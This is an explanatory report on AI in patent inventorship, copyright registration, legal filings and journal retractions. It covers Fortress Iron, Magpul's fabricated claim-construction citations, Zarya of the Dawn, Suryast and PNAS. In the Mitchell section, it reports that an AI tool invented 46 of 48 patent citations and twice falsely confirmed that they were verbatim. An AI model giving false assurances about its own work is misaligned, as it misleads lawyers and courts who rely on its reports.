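The question of who invented what usually comes up in a lawsuit. A patent owner sues a competitor, and the competitor looks for a reason the patent is invalid. During discovery, each side has to hand over relevant documents, which can include an engineer's exchanges with a chatbot. Buyers and licensees may also ask about inventorship before they pay.

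The competitor has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that the named inventor is wrong, a higher standard than in most civil disputes. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) points out that records too thin to show who conceived an invention are also too thin to show that the named inventor did not. An owner with no records may therefore be safer in court than one with a full chat log. This advantage disappears in a derivation proceeding, a dispute over whether one applicant took the invention from another, because the patent owner may have to prove how it arrived at the invention.

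A recent case shows the limits of section 256, the rule for correcting a patent's named inventors. Fortress Iron held two patents on ready-made cable railing panels. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control contractor, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, had suggested changes to the mechanism that tightens the cables, but the patents did not name them. During a lawsuit against a competitor, Fortress conceded that they were co-inventors. It found and added Lin but could not find Huang, who had left his job years earlier without a forwarding address. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit held that a patent naming the wrong inventors is invalid if the owner cannot correct the error, and Fortress lost both patents.

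Fortress had not deceived anyone, and the court did not need to find that it had. If an applicant deliberately names the wrong inventor, a judge can impose a separate penalty by refusing to enforce the patent at all. IPWatchdog's *The Inventorship Squeeze* (2026) describes these as two independent risks. The second requires proof of intent to deceive, and a lack of records does not prove intent.

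### A hypothetical patent

Suppose Ana Ruiz, an engineer at an irrigation company, asks an AI model to design a drip nozzle that hard water will not clog. The model returns 40 designs. She likes number 17, in which a slotted rubber disc flexes to shed the scale. In testing, the rubber tears at the ends of the slots, so she adds small round holes there, which stops the tearing.

The company files an application that names Ruiz as the only inventor and doesn't mention the AI. It has two claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects. Claim 1 covers any nozzle with the slotted disc, and claim 2 covers the disc with the round holes. The examiner searches for earlier nozzles like this one, finds none, presumes that Ruiz is the inventor and allows both claims.

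Four years later, the company sues a rival that sells nozzles with slotted discs. The rival obtains Ruiz's chat log and argues that the machine invented claim 1. Her prompt does not help her, because it describes a problem but no solution. But if she can explain why the flexing disc works and why the other 39 designs would have clogged, she has a decent argument that she formed the complete idea in her own mind. IPWatchdog recommends keeping the rejected options, and the reasons for rejecting them, as evidence of this. If she deleted them and picked number 17 because it scored best, she has much less evidence that she did.

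If the judge concludes from the log that nobody conceived the disc, the company cannot correct the patent. Section 256 would not help because there is no person to add as an inventor, and rewriting the claim would not change who had the idea.

Claim 2 is harder because Ruiz thought of the round holes herself. According to 商傳媒, the Nixon Peabody lawyers read *Fortress Iron* as a warning that one claim without a human inventor could be a "poison pill" that invalidates the whole patent. That may go too far, because *Fortress Iron* was about a person missing from the list of inventors, and nobody is missing here. Ruiz belongs on the patent because of claim 2, so a court could strike out claim 1 and leave the rest, and the rival would still win because its discs have no round holes.

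The case changes if a contractor, Ben, sketched the slotted disc for Ruiz a week before she typed her prompt. The company can ask to add him as an inventor, and the patent survives if it can find him. But each co-inventor is presumed to own a share of the entire patent. Unless Ben has signed his share over, he can let the rival use the invention, and the lawsuit may still fail.

Ruiz would probably find it easier to show a German court that she invented claim 1. She set the task, chose the design and tested it, which looks like a significant influence on the result. So a patent on the same nozzle could be valid in Germany and invalid in the United States.

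### Should the law recognise AI inventors?

Thaler's group mainly argues that patents on AI-made inventions would encourage people to build inventive machines and publish what the machines find. It gives the example of a new medicine, where most of the cost is in clinical trials rather than in discovering the drug. The group says a company needs patent protection to pay for those trials, whether a person or a machine discovered the drug.

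This is a good argument for protecting AI-made inventions, but a weaker one for naming the AI as inventor, because Germany can protect such inventions when the application names a person. The argument is stronger in the United States, where an invention that no human conceived cannot be patented. According to 商傳媒, the Nixon Peabody lawyers advise companies without a clear human inventor to consider keeping the technology secret, which is the result Thaler's group warned about.

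Opponents reply that the inventor's name matters legally because the right to a patent passes from the inventor to the owner, and a machine has no right to pass on. Companies own most patents without having invented anything, as Thaler's side points out, but they get their rights from employees, through a contract or a rule of employment law. For DABUS, a legislature would have to write a rule giving a machine's inventions to its owner, its developer or its user. Thaler was all three, so his case did not require that choice.

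A US patent must name every inventor, and it may name only humans. Volpe Koenig, a patent law firm, concludes that a patent would therefore be invalid if a court recognised an AI as a joint inventor. People who want credit for AI systems need a new statute, because winning that argument in court would invalidate the patents they hope to protect.

Thaler told Tappin that he was losing because he had been open about the AI's role, and that an applicant who kept quiet would have met no objection. Tappin said this was "no doubt correct" and suggested that lawmakers might consider requiring applicants to identify AI-generated inventions. Such a rule would have the same weakness as the courts' disclosure rules, because examiners would have no quick way to catch applicants who stayed silent. In Germany, an applicant can mention the AI's role without losing the patent, as long as a person clearly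 claims to be the inventor.

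## Patent lawyers who filed invented citations

Quotations from patents are easy to check because patents are public. In April 2025, Brian Mitchell, a San Francisco patent lawyer, gave a federal court in Pennsylvania 48 citations to patent records, 46 of which were false.

Mitchell represented Magpul Industries, a maker of firearms accessories that had accused Mission First Tactical of infringing its patents on ammunition magazines. In a patent suit, the judge decides what the disputed words in the patents mean, a step called claim construction that often settles who wins. Judges rely mainly on the intrinsic record, which consists of the patent's text and drawings and its prosecution history (the letters the applicant and the examiner exchanged before the grant).

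Each side lists its proposed meanings in a joint chart, with the passages that support them. In Magpul and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Claim Construction Chart*, filed on 2 April 2025, Mission First argued that one term was too vague to be valid or, failing that, meant "ribs or protrusions". It supported this reading with column and line numbers from the patent and page numbers from the applicant's letters. According to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*, Mitchell proposed meanings for 10 terms, citing the patents' descriptions 22 times and their prosecution histories 26 times. Only two of the 48 citations were real, both to the descriptions.

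Two weeks later, Mission First's lawyers spotted the problem in the citations for two of the terms. Mitchell checked the rest of his half, found many more errors, and sent a corrected chart the next day. He told the judge about the errors in Magpul and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Status Report* (2025), filed on 18 April. He wrote that he had taken on more work than he could manage alone and had not checked the citations thoroughly against the documents. He asked that any sanction fall on him and not on Magpul. The corrected chart kept the same proposed meanings, so by his account real passages had supported them all along, and he found those passages within a day.

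Mission First's lawyer, Jason Jackson, told the court that this case was worse than earlier AI cases because Mitchell had made up evidence, not just legal citations. He has a point, since a judge who believed the quotations might have misinterpreted the patents. But the court already had the real documents, and a judge who opened them would have found the errors as easily as Jackson did.

Magpul hired one law firm to apologise at a hearing on 28 April and another, in May, to take over the patent work. Mitchell stayed on the case but lost the lead role. Jackson estimated the cost of untangling the chart at around $10,000. Magpul's new lawyer argued that no precedent supported sanctioning a company when its lawyer had taken full responsibility. Judge Karen Marston replied that she expected any sanction to fall on Mitchell, and encouraged Mission First to ask for one. In mid-May the two sides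 were still negotiating a remedy. Separately, Magpul dropped one of its three patents from the suit because it had surrendered that patent before suing, in exchange for a reissued version.

More than a year later, on 27 August 2026, the patent office posted an order publicly reprimanding Mitchell. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) describes the order as the first of its kind. The office disciplined him even though he had filed the chart in court.

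### Why the second AI tool did not catch the errors

Mitchell told Marston that he had uploaded the patent records to an AI tool and asked it for supporting passages. He twice asked the tool to confirm that the quotations were word for word, and both times it did. *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026) also recounts that he then gave the results to a different AI tool. Mitchell said the second tool missed the errors and "compounded the problem". He stressed that both were top-of-the-line products, not consumer ones.

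The first two checks were weak because Mitchell was asking the tool about its own output. Unless it runs a search, a language model asked whether a quotation is accurate does not look the words up. It predicts a likely answer from text that includes its own earlier quotations. Steven Schwartz got the same false reassurance when he asked ChatGPT whether the *Varghese* case was real.

Uploading the documents should have helped, but prosecution histories can run to hundreds of pages, and many tools pass only selected excerpts to the model. Converting a patent to plain text can also scramble its columns and line numbers. Without the layout, a model can still produce a citation in the right form, such as "column 4, lines 39 to 52", but the numbers are guesses.

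A second tool helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had caught each false citation with a probability of one half, it would have flagged about 23 of the 46, enough to make any lawyer open the patents. Mitchell's written account, that the check "failed to identify the extent of the problem", is consistent with a few warnings, but not with anywhere near 23. This suggests that the second tool was not comparing the quotations with the records. If it received only the chart, it could judge only whether the quotations sounded like patent language, and those produced by the first tool did.

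An ordinary text search would have worked better, because it can check whether each quoted sentence is in the patent without relying on a model's judgment. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch saw a similar gain when they gave models a tool for testing web links. A text search would not show whether a genuine passage supports the proposed meaning, so a lawyer would still have to read the 48 passages.

### Other errors in patent suits

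Some patent lawyers have cited cases that do not exist. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers for Lexos, a technology company, had broken Rule 11 by signing filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented legal authority. None had caught the fabrications. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the citations came from ChatGPT. Sandeep Seth, who took responsibility, had to pay $5,000 and lost his admission to the court. The fines totaled $12,000, according to ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions*.

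A Delaware lawyer avoided a penalty. He had drafted a brief on claim construction with an AI system called Strongsuit, and later found that the brief proposed meanings his client had never argued for. He had edited the draft by jumping from section to section and had missed a page. He told the other side, which had not complained, and the parties then told the court. He argued that he had broken no rule, because the law and evidence he cited were real, and compared his errors to taking a position that the court later rejects.

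In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves noted that the other side had spent time answering arguments that the lawyer then withdrew. But he had disclosed the errors quickly and had not been evasive, so she declined to sanction him in August 2026. The patent office published Mitchell's reprimand a week later. Mitchell had also admitted his errors within days, but only after his opponent had found the first ones, and his quotations were invented.

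### Anthony Matos and the cases he had not read

In March 2025, before it reprimanded Mitchell, the office reprimanded Anthony Matos, a New York lawyer, for invented citations in a trade mark brief. USPTO's *In the Matter of Anthony Matos*, the settlement order, sets out the agreed facts. Another party had asked the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, the office's tribunal for such disputes, to cancel a trade mark owned by Matos's client. Matos had never handled a trade mark case before. His brief of September 2023 argued that an agreement between the two sides ruled out the challenge.

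The opponent objected to three of his citations. One quotation was not in the decision he cited, and another decision did not discuss the point he cited it for. The opponent treated the third, *E.J. Brach Corp. v. Gilbert/Robinson*, as a real but irrelevant case, but the board found that it did not exist. The board then found four more bad citations, two of them also to invented cases.

Matos admitted at a hearing that he had not read the decisions, and said he had no access to the books that print them. He said he had found them through blog posts and articles online. He also said he had used generative AI to learn how the board's proceedings work, but not to draft the brief. The order records this account but does not decide whether it is true.

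It has not been proven that Matos used AI. The three invented cases, each with a plausible reference number, look like a chatbot's work, and the office ordered him to take two hours of training on generative AI. But according to the public notice, the office reprimanded him only for not reading cases he had found online, and he could have copied AI-generated citations from a blog post. This would explain how Mitchell's reprimand, 17 months later, could count as the first one based on AI.

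Matos's client won anyway, because the board accepted the argument about the agreement and refused to cancel the trade mark. That argument had not needed the false citations. Matos did not tell the New York authorities about his reprimand, although the state's rules require it. In *Matter of Matos* (2025), New York's Appellate Division, First Department, publicly censured him for the same conduct. He argued that he had been inexperienced, not deceitful, but the court held that New York's rules are substantially similar to the ones he had admitted breaking.

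### What people promise when they file at the patent office

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office has a regulation, 37 C.F.R. 11.18, that works much like Rule 11 in the courts. It applies to anyone who presents a paper to the office, including people without a lawyer, and "presenting" covers signing, filing or later arguing for it. The person certifies that the statements they make from their own knowledge are true and that they believe their other statements are true, and a deliberate lie can be a crime. As under Rule 11, they also certify that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law and evidence behind the paper.

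Matos broke this rule. It did not govern Mitchell's chart, because he filed the chart in court, where Rule 11 applied.

The USPTO applied the regulation to AI in its *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024), citing *Mata* and stating that "simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool" is not a reasonable inquiry. The person who files a paper has to review it, confirm the citations and correct any errors. Two months earlier, the USPTO had told its tribunals that a reasonable inquiry can include finding out how someone prepared a paper and whether the method may have introduced mistakes. On that view, a filer who knows that a chatbot chose the quotations has a reason to look them up.

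The guidance does not have the force of law and adds no new duties. Like Florida's court rule, it leaves people free to use AI without saying so, unless the office asks or the use affects whether the invention qualifies for a patent. But it identifies several ways in which AI could put false or useless material on the office's record:

- Applicants tell the examiner about earlier inventions on a standard form, and software can fill it with references that nobody has read. The person who signs must have reviewed every item, and padding the form with irrelevant ones may break the rule by wasting the examiner's time.
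- A patent may describe experiments that nobody has carried out, as long as readers can tell them from real ones. By convention, the drafter puts imagined experiments in the present or future tense. An AI draft that puts one in the past tense turns it into a false claim about a result.
- Trade mark owners have to show their mark in use on something they sell. An AI-generated picture of a product that is not on the market is false evidence.

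If someone breaks the rule, the USPTO can strike the paper, end the proceedings or refer a lawyer for discipline. It can reprimand practitioners, put them on probation, suspend them or exclude them from practice for at least five years. Mitchell and Matos received lighter sanctions than a practitioner named Tendler, whom the office suspended for four years in 2014 after he failed to correct a sworn declaration he had filed and later learned was inaccurate.

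### Could a false statement cost someone a patent?

The false chart did not endanger Magpul's patents, because the office had granted them long before Mitchell wrote it. The danger is greater when a false statement helps to obtain the patent. For example, an examiner might reject a claim to a new hinge because an earlier patent describes something similar. The applicant's lawyer might then reply with an AI-invented quotation, supposedly from the earlier patent, advising against that design. The examiner has the earlier patent and may notice that the quotation is false, but if not, the reply may persuade them to allow the claim.

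The office's rules bar it from granting a patent if the applicant committed or attempted fraud on the office. After the grant, a judge can hold the whole patent unenforceable, as when an applicant deliberately names the wrong inventor. To get that ruling, a rival sued by the owner must prove intent to deceive and, in most cases, that the office would otherwise have refused the patent. A lawyer who trusted a chatbot did not mean to deceive anyone. If the lawyer discovered the error and kept quiet, as Tendler did, intent would be easier to prove.

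The rival can also make a simpler argument by showing the judge the earlier patent and contending that the hinge was obvious, which requires no proof of what the lawyer knew. An owner would probably lose the patent this way if the invention was obvious, but would probably keep it despite the false quotation if the invention deserved protection.

The office is reluctant to take away a granted patent as a punishment. Mondaq's *Cancellation of Claims Deemed an Inappropriate Sanction* describes a dispute, unrelated to AI, in which the office's acting director disapproved of cancelling a patent's claims to punish its owner's misconduct. The acting director thought it was better to make the owner pay the other side's expenses.

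The USPTO is quicker to act against applications. It has ended more than 3,800 patent applications for rule violations since the start of its 2025 financial year, in a campaign against people who represent applicants without authority. It has gone further with trade marks, terminating existing registrations as well as applications. In August 2025 it terminated over 52,000 trade mark applications and registrations connected to one foreign filing firm, which had faked lawyers' signatures and submitted fake evidence that the marks were in use. The office did not base either action on the use of AI.

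No owner appears to have lost a patent because of a false statement that AI wrote, perhaps partly because too little time has passed. Patents take years to obtain, and often nobody reads a prosecution history closely until the owner sues, so errors in applications drafted with chatbots since 2023 may go unnoticed for years.

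## Copyright registrations narrowed or withdrawn after AI use came to light

In September 2022 the US Copyright Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova, and within weeks it began reconsidering the registration. Kashtanova had written the text, generated the pictures with Midjourney, an AI service that makes images from typed descriptions, and cropped and arranged them into panels. The application named Kashtanova as the author of a "comic book" and did not mention AI.

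Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* reports that Kashtanova announced the registration on Instagram and claimed to have been "open" with the office about how the comic was made. Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Partially Allows Registration of Work Having AI Generated Images* says the office learned of the Midjourney use from Kashtanova's social media posts. Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright* mentions online press accounts instead, but either way the office found out because Kashtanova had talked about it in public.

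On 28 October 2022 the office told Kashtanova that it would cancel the registration unless it received evidence that a person had created the work. Kashtanova's lawyer argued that Midjourney was only a tool and that, even if it was more, Kashtanova had chosen and arranged the text and images. In January 2023, while the case was still open, the office's online records showed the registration as cancelled. The office attributed this to a system error, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Pilot Public Records System Mistakenly Reflects Cancellation of Registration* (2023).

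In a letter of 21 February 2023, the office accepted that Kashtanova was the author of the text and of the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not of the individual pictures. Robert Kasunic wrote in the letter that the office would cancel the old certificate because it did not exclude the Midjourney material. As quoted by The Fashion Law, he said the replacement would keep the original effective date and the public record would explain the change. Other artists can therefore reuse a single picture from the comic, but they can't copy its text or reproduce its sequence of panels.

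### The test of human authorship

Three weeks later, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) set out an approach for all applicants. Examiners ask whether a person made the work with a machine's help or the machine conceived and carried out the parts that count as authorship, such as the wording, the drawing or the arrangement.

The Copyright Office treats a prompt like an instruction to a hired artist. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare can expect it to mention copyright and sound like Shakespeare, but the software determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. Asking for revisions gives the user more influence, but the software still controls how they are carried out.

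People can hold copyright in what they add to AI material by changing it substantially or combining pieces of it creatively. The office had a precedent in a 1997 case about a book whose publishers attributed its words to spirits. The court held that copyright could cover the human selection and arrangement of the revelations, but not the revelations themselves. The office's decision on *Zarya* likewise protected the human selection and arrangement of the material, but not the images Midjourney generated.

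On 21 September 2022, Jason Allen applied to register a picture that had won a prize at a state fair, naming himself as sole author and not mentioning AI. The picture had made national news, so the U.S. Copyright Office knew he had used Midjourney before it registered anything. *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the office's brief in the lawsuit that followed, reports that the examiner asked for Allen's prompts. He refused, but said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, chosen one result, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The office offered to register his own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image. He declined, and the office refused the application.

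The Copyright Office takes the 624 attempts as evidence against Allen, reasoning that he would not have needed so many if his prompts had controlled the picture. Midjourney builds each image from random visual noise, and the noise and the training data determine most of what appears. Allen compares the software to a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that photographs can have authors. The comparison is partly fair, since photographers also take hundreds of shots and keep one. But a photographer determines what the picture looks like by deciding where to stand, what to include and when to press the shutter, while Allen did not know what his would look like until Midjourney generated it. In January 2026 the office asked the Colorado court to uphold its refusal, and no ruling appears to have followed.

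### Works whose makers declared the AI

Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, got a copyright registration in January 2025 for *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture made entirely of AI-generated material. He generated an image and then had the software redraw chosen areas of it, about 35 times, until he had the composition he wanted. The Copyright Office first refused the work, then registered it after he sent a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI material, but not the individual pieces.

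Keirsey used far fewer steps than Allen, but he decided what went where. Allen chose one finished image from hundreds without combining anything, so he had no arrangement to claim. The office decides case by case whether a user who redraws three areas of a picture instead of 35 has done enough.

Stephen Thaler, whose patent applications named his AI system DABUS as the inventor, also disclosed AI's role when he applied in 2018 to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. His application described it as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". The Copyright Office refused registration because the picture had no human author, and its Review Board upheld the refusal in February 2022.

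In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, holding that the Copyright Act requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Act does not define an author, but many of its rules make no sense for a machine. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2026, according to Complete Music Update's *Only humans can be authors say Canadian music publishers*, so the refusal to register Thaler's picture is final. The ruling leaves Allen's question open because Thaler had credited software with the whole picture.

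Thaler came closer to success in India. He applied there in May 2022 to register the same picture, this time naming the author as DABUS, the software he had called the Creativity Machine in the American case. Under Indian law, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever "causes the work to be created". In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), dated 31 August, the registrar found that the picture was original enough for copyright. He also found that Thaler could be its author, but that DABUS could not because it is not a person in law. Thaler had built and configured the system and supplied his own photographs as training material.

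At a hearing in June 2026, the registrar invited Thaler to put his own name in the author field. Thaler would agree only if the register also credited DABUS as the picture's generator, and the registrar rejected the application. Thaler argued that leaving DABUS out would mislead people into thinking he had made the picture himself. The registrar replied that the register has to show who can license a work, and that a machine cannot pass on a copyright it cannot own. The registrar left open whether a properly worded application could include a neutral note about the technology. Thaler could therefore probably own the copyright in India if he named himself as author, although he cannot own it in the United States.

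### Suryast, with an AI as co-author

Ankit Sahni, one of Thaler's representatives at the Indian hearings, had already registered the copyright in a picture, *Suryast*, in two countries with himself and the RAGHAV Artificial Intelligence Painting App as co-authors. He gave the app his own photograph of a sunset, van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as a model for the style, and a number setting how strongly to apply that style, and the app produced the picture. Sahni calls his applications "legal test cases", according to CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic in Canada.

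India's copyright office registered *Suryast* in November 2020. A year later it sent Sahni a notice of withdrawal and asked him about the app's legal status. Sahni replied that Indian copyright law, unlike Indian patent and trade mark law, does not let the registrar review his own decisions or withdraw a registration, and that the registrar could only ask a high court to correct the register. Managing IP's *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author* quotes him predicting that the office was unlikely to go to court.

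The picture was still registered in December 2023, according to SpicyIP's *Ankit Sahni's AI "Co-authored" Artwork Denied Registration by US* (2023), and no later withdrawal appears to be public. The August 2026 order makes the entry look wrong, since an app is not a person and so cannot be a co-author either. But the registrar limited that order to Thaler's application, and refusing an application does not require the power that Sahni disputes.

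Canada registered *Suryast* on 1 December 2021. The Canadian office's online system issues certificates instantly, and the office has said it does not verify ownership or any other details on the form. CIPPIC complained several times, but the office would not change the register and told the clinic to go to court. The clinic did so on 8 July 2024, asking the court to delete the registration or, failing that, to remove RAGHAV as co-author.

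CIPPIC argues that software cannot exercise the "skill and judgment" that Canadian law requires, and that Sahni's choice of three inputs was too trivial to make him the author. Sahni answers that he took the photograph with a specific artistic aim, and that the app made its own distinct contribution. He also points out that Canadian law already accepts non-human "makers" of films. Thaler's lawyers made a similar argument about film producers in India, but the registrar there rejected it. According to Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India* (2026), he reasoned that a company can be the author of a film because it is already a legal person and is the film's business and creative mastermind.

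The Canadian court also has to decide whether CIPPIC is an "interested person" entitled to bring the case, since it has no stake in the picture. HPK (2026), writing on a Canadian copyright blog, says the application appears to be unprecedented. Sahni takes no position on that point. In June 2026 the court let a trade association, Music Publishers Canada, make submissions. Music Publishers Canada (2026) filed them on 15 July, arguing that only humans can be authors but that courts should judge AI-assisted works case by case. CIPPIC was waiting for a hearing date when it last reported on the case, and the registration still stands.

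The US Copyright Office refused to register *Suryast* for lack of human authorship. Sahni's company sued the office in California over the refusal, according to a PetaPixel report that Currier (2026) reposted in May.

| Work | Office | What the application said about AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn* | United States | Nothing | Registered 2022; cancelled and replaced by a narrower registration in 2023 |
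| Allen's prize-winning picture | United States | Nothing | Refused, because he would not exclude the AI image; lawsuit pending |
| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | United States | AI material declared | Registered 2025 for selection and arrangement |
| *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* | United States | Made by software alone | Refused; Supreme Court declined the appeal in 2026 |
| *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* | India | AI named as author | Refused 2026; Thaler could have named himself |
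| *Suryast* | India | AI named as co-author | Registered 2020; notice of withdrawal sent, but no known withdrawal |
| *Suryast* | Canada | AI named as co-author | Registered 2021; court challenge pending |
| *Suryast* | United States | AI named as co-author | Refused 2023; lawsuit filed |

Copyright is easy to register in Canada, India and the United States, but the three countries differ over who can cancel a registration. The Canadian office left cancellation to the courts, and Sahni says the Indian office must do the same. According to Lauriat and Brauneis in *Cancelling Copyrights*, American judges can cancel invalid patents and trade mark registrations but not copyright registrations. A judge who finds a copyright registration faulty can ignore it in the case at hand, but only the Copyright Office can remove it from the register.

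### Correcting an old registration

The March 2023 guidance also covers works that people had already registered. Applicants must declare any AI-generated content that is more than trivial and describe what a person contributed. They must use the longer Standard Application because the shorter forms have no field for excluding material. Anyone whose pending application left out AI content should tell the office.

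Anyone whose work is already registered should file a supplementary registration, which claims the human contribution and disclaims the rest. Both registrations stay on the record with their own dates, and a court can decide later which date applies. Otherwise, the Copyright Office may cancel the original registration if it learns that essential information was missing, as it did with *Zarya*, and a court may disregard the registration in an infringement suit.

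Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, courts can invalidate a registration over inaccurate information only if the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known the accurate information. The Supreme Court held in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) that the applicant must have been actually aware of the error or wilfully blind to it.

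Suppose a writer registered a children's book in late 2022, with her own text and 20 AI-generated pictures, and did not mention AI. In 2026 she sues a publisher for copying the text, and the publisher finds an old post in which she thanked Midjourney. She has a good argument that she did not know her application was inaccurate, because the Copyright Office had not yet published its guidance on AI when she applied. A writer who filed the same application in 2026 would find that much harder to argue.

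The other condition is less clear. She can argue that the office would have given her a narrower certificate if she had told the truth, as it did with Kashtanova. The publisher can argue that the office refuses applications that claim AI material without excluding it, as it refused Allen's. In its brief in Allen's case, the office cites a 2023 ruling by a judge in New Mexico, who invalidated a registration because the owner had knowingly failed to exclude another person's work.

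An author who loses a registration still has the copyright in her text, because copyright exists from the moment of creation. But American authors generally need a registration before they can sue. If she has to register again, the later date may also prevent her from recovering legal fees and statutory damages, which courts can award without proof of loss, for copying that began earlier. Kashtanova therefore benefited from a replacement certificate that kept the original date. Registration would not help an author if a publisher copied only her AI-generated pictures, since she would have no copyright in them to enforce.

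On this reading, people who made an honest mistake before March 2023 risk less by doing nothing than the guidance suggests. But filing a correction is cheap, and it prevents a dispute over what the author knew.

### Relying on the applicant's word

The US Copyright Office does not appear to have published a count of registrations corrected or cancelled because of AI. According to the same brief, the office had knowingly registered hundreds of works involving AI by January 2025 and thousands by January 2026. It receives about half a million applications a year, or nearly 1.5 million between the March 2023 guidance and the brief, so even 9,000 AI registrations would be well under 1% of the total. Some applicants are probably not declaring AI material in their work, though nobody knows how many.

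Some applicants who don't disclose AI use may be confused. Kashtanova claimed to have been open with the U.S. Copyright Office, and the guidance describes other applicants who named an AI tool in a work's title or acknowledgements but left it off the form. Clearer instructions can help these people, and the office announced in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* that it would supplement the guidance. A yes-or-no question about AI on every form would help more, because it would reach people who never read the guidance. Anyone who answered falsely would also have trouble claiming later that they had not known the information was wrong.

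Deliberate concealment of AI use is harder for the Copyright Office to handle. An examiner can ask questions, as Allen's did, but needs a reason to suspect AI use, and both Allen and Kashtanova came to the office's attention through publicity. If an author doesn't disclose using Midjourney, the office has only the look of the picture to go on, and AI-detection software can't prove that a machine made it. Concealment also gives the author a broader registration. Courts presume that a copyright registered within five years of publication is valid, and the presumption would then cover the AI-generated pictures too. A defendant in a lawsuit can demand the author's prompts and files, but most registered works are never litigated.

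Some applicants lose much more than others by disclosing AI use. Kashtanova lost registration for the pictures but kept it for everything else, and Allen could probably have registered his retouching, so disclosure is a reasonable choice for authors like them. Someone who typed one prompt and registered the result would lose the whole registration by disclosing it, so under the American rule, the applicants with the weakest claims have the strongest reason to lie. India's approach largely removes that reason because a person who caused the work to be created can own it, but India may then grant copyright in pictures to which a person contributed very little.

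Disclosing AI use also has no effect if nobody reads the application. Sahni listed an AI as his co-author on his Canadian application, and the system issued the certificate immediately.

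## Journal papers retracted for invented references

Editors and reviewers read a journal article far more closely than a copyright examiner reads an application form, but they look up few of its references. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading American journal, published "Curiouser and curiouser: Meningeal lymphoid structures in the aging brain" on 29 September 2025 and retracted it on 6 July 2026. The article was a commentary, a short piece in which specialists discuss recent research without presenting experiments of their own. Iftach Shaked of Ariel University in Israel wrote it with a colleague at Tel Aviv University, and they had not looked up its references.

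### What went wrong at PNAS

*谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了* (2026), a Chinese news report from 知识分子, goes through the retraction notice for a commentary that cited more than ten works, most of which were in no public database. According to the report, the editors noticed citations that they could not verify. The authors admitted that they had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to format the reference list. They gave it PubMed IDs, which identify papers in the US government's index of biomedical research, and did not check the finished references it returned before submitting.

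Typing a PubMed ID into PubMed brings up the paper's title, authors and journal, and reference-management programs do the same lookup automatically. A language model that doesn't consult the index mostly has to guess, because the number is unrelated to the paper's subject. Copilot can search the web, but it probably didn't look these numbers up, since most of the references were wrong.

If the authors' account is accurate, they started with real papers, unlike Steven Schwartz, who asked ChatGPT to find him cases. Copilot then replaced those papers with invented ones during a clerical step that many authors would think safe to give to an AI tool. Looking up two or three of the numbers in PubMed would have exposed the problem.

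The authors had also made Figure 1 with generative AI. PNAS holds authors fully responsible for anything AI produces in their articles, and bans making images with AI tools unless the research is about the software itself. The references broke the rules because they were false and nobody had checked them, but the figure broke them even if it was accurate. A journal can replace a drawing, so the figure alone might not have led to a retraction.

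### Three other retractions

"Forty Years of Fertility Transition in Hong Kong", a University of Hong Kong paper, appeared in *China Population and Development Studies*, a Springer Nature journal, in autumn 2025. The journal retracted it two months later, on 15 December, because AI had invented some of the references. The first author was a doctoral student. Professor Paul Yip, the corresponding author, who dealt with the journal on the authors' behalf, asked for the retraction. 知识分子 reports that Yip gave up his post as associate dean and his research-related duties, and that the university said it would handle the student's case under its disciplinary procedures.

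The *Journal of Medical Ethics* took about eight months to retract an article on biased algorithms in health care. Its only author was a pupil at a public high school in Massachusetts. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, reported in July 2026 that the journal had found he used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and did not verify them. He agreed to the retraction.

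The notice of 28 May 2026 also cites "evidence of peer review manipulation", which usually means that someone arranged for friendly or fictitious reviewers. BMJ Group, the publisher, declined to explain, so it is unclear who manipulated the review or how. If the review was rigged, the paper is poor evidence of what ordinary reviewers miss. Retraction Watch then asked about a gene-editing paper he had published in August 2025, which listed two universities as his affiliations. One had no record of him, and the other had a student of the same name but could not confirm that it was the same person. Frontiers, which published that paper, began an investigation.

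The fourth paper was an editorial on attacks on academic freedom, published in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* in May 2026 and written by the journal's two editors, Anastasia Christou and Steve Lambert, and its deputy editor, Rosalind Latiner Raby. According to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*, at least nine of its 31 references were to non-existent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. The editorial credited John Skrentny, a professor in San Diego, with an article on self-censorship in a journal to which he had never submitted anything.

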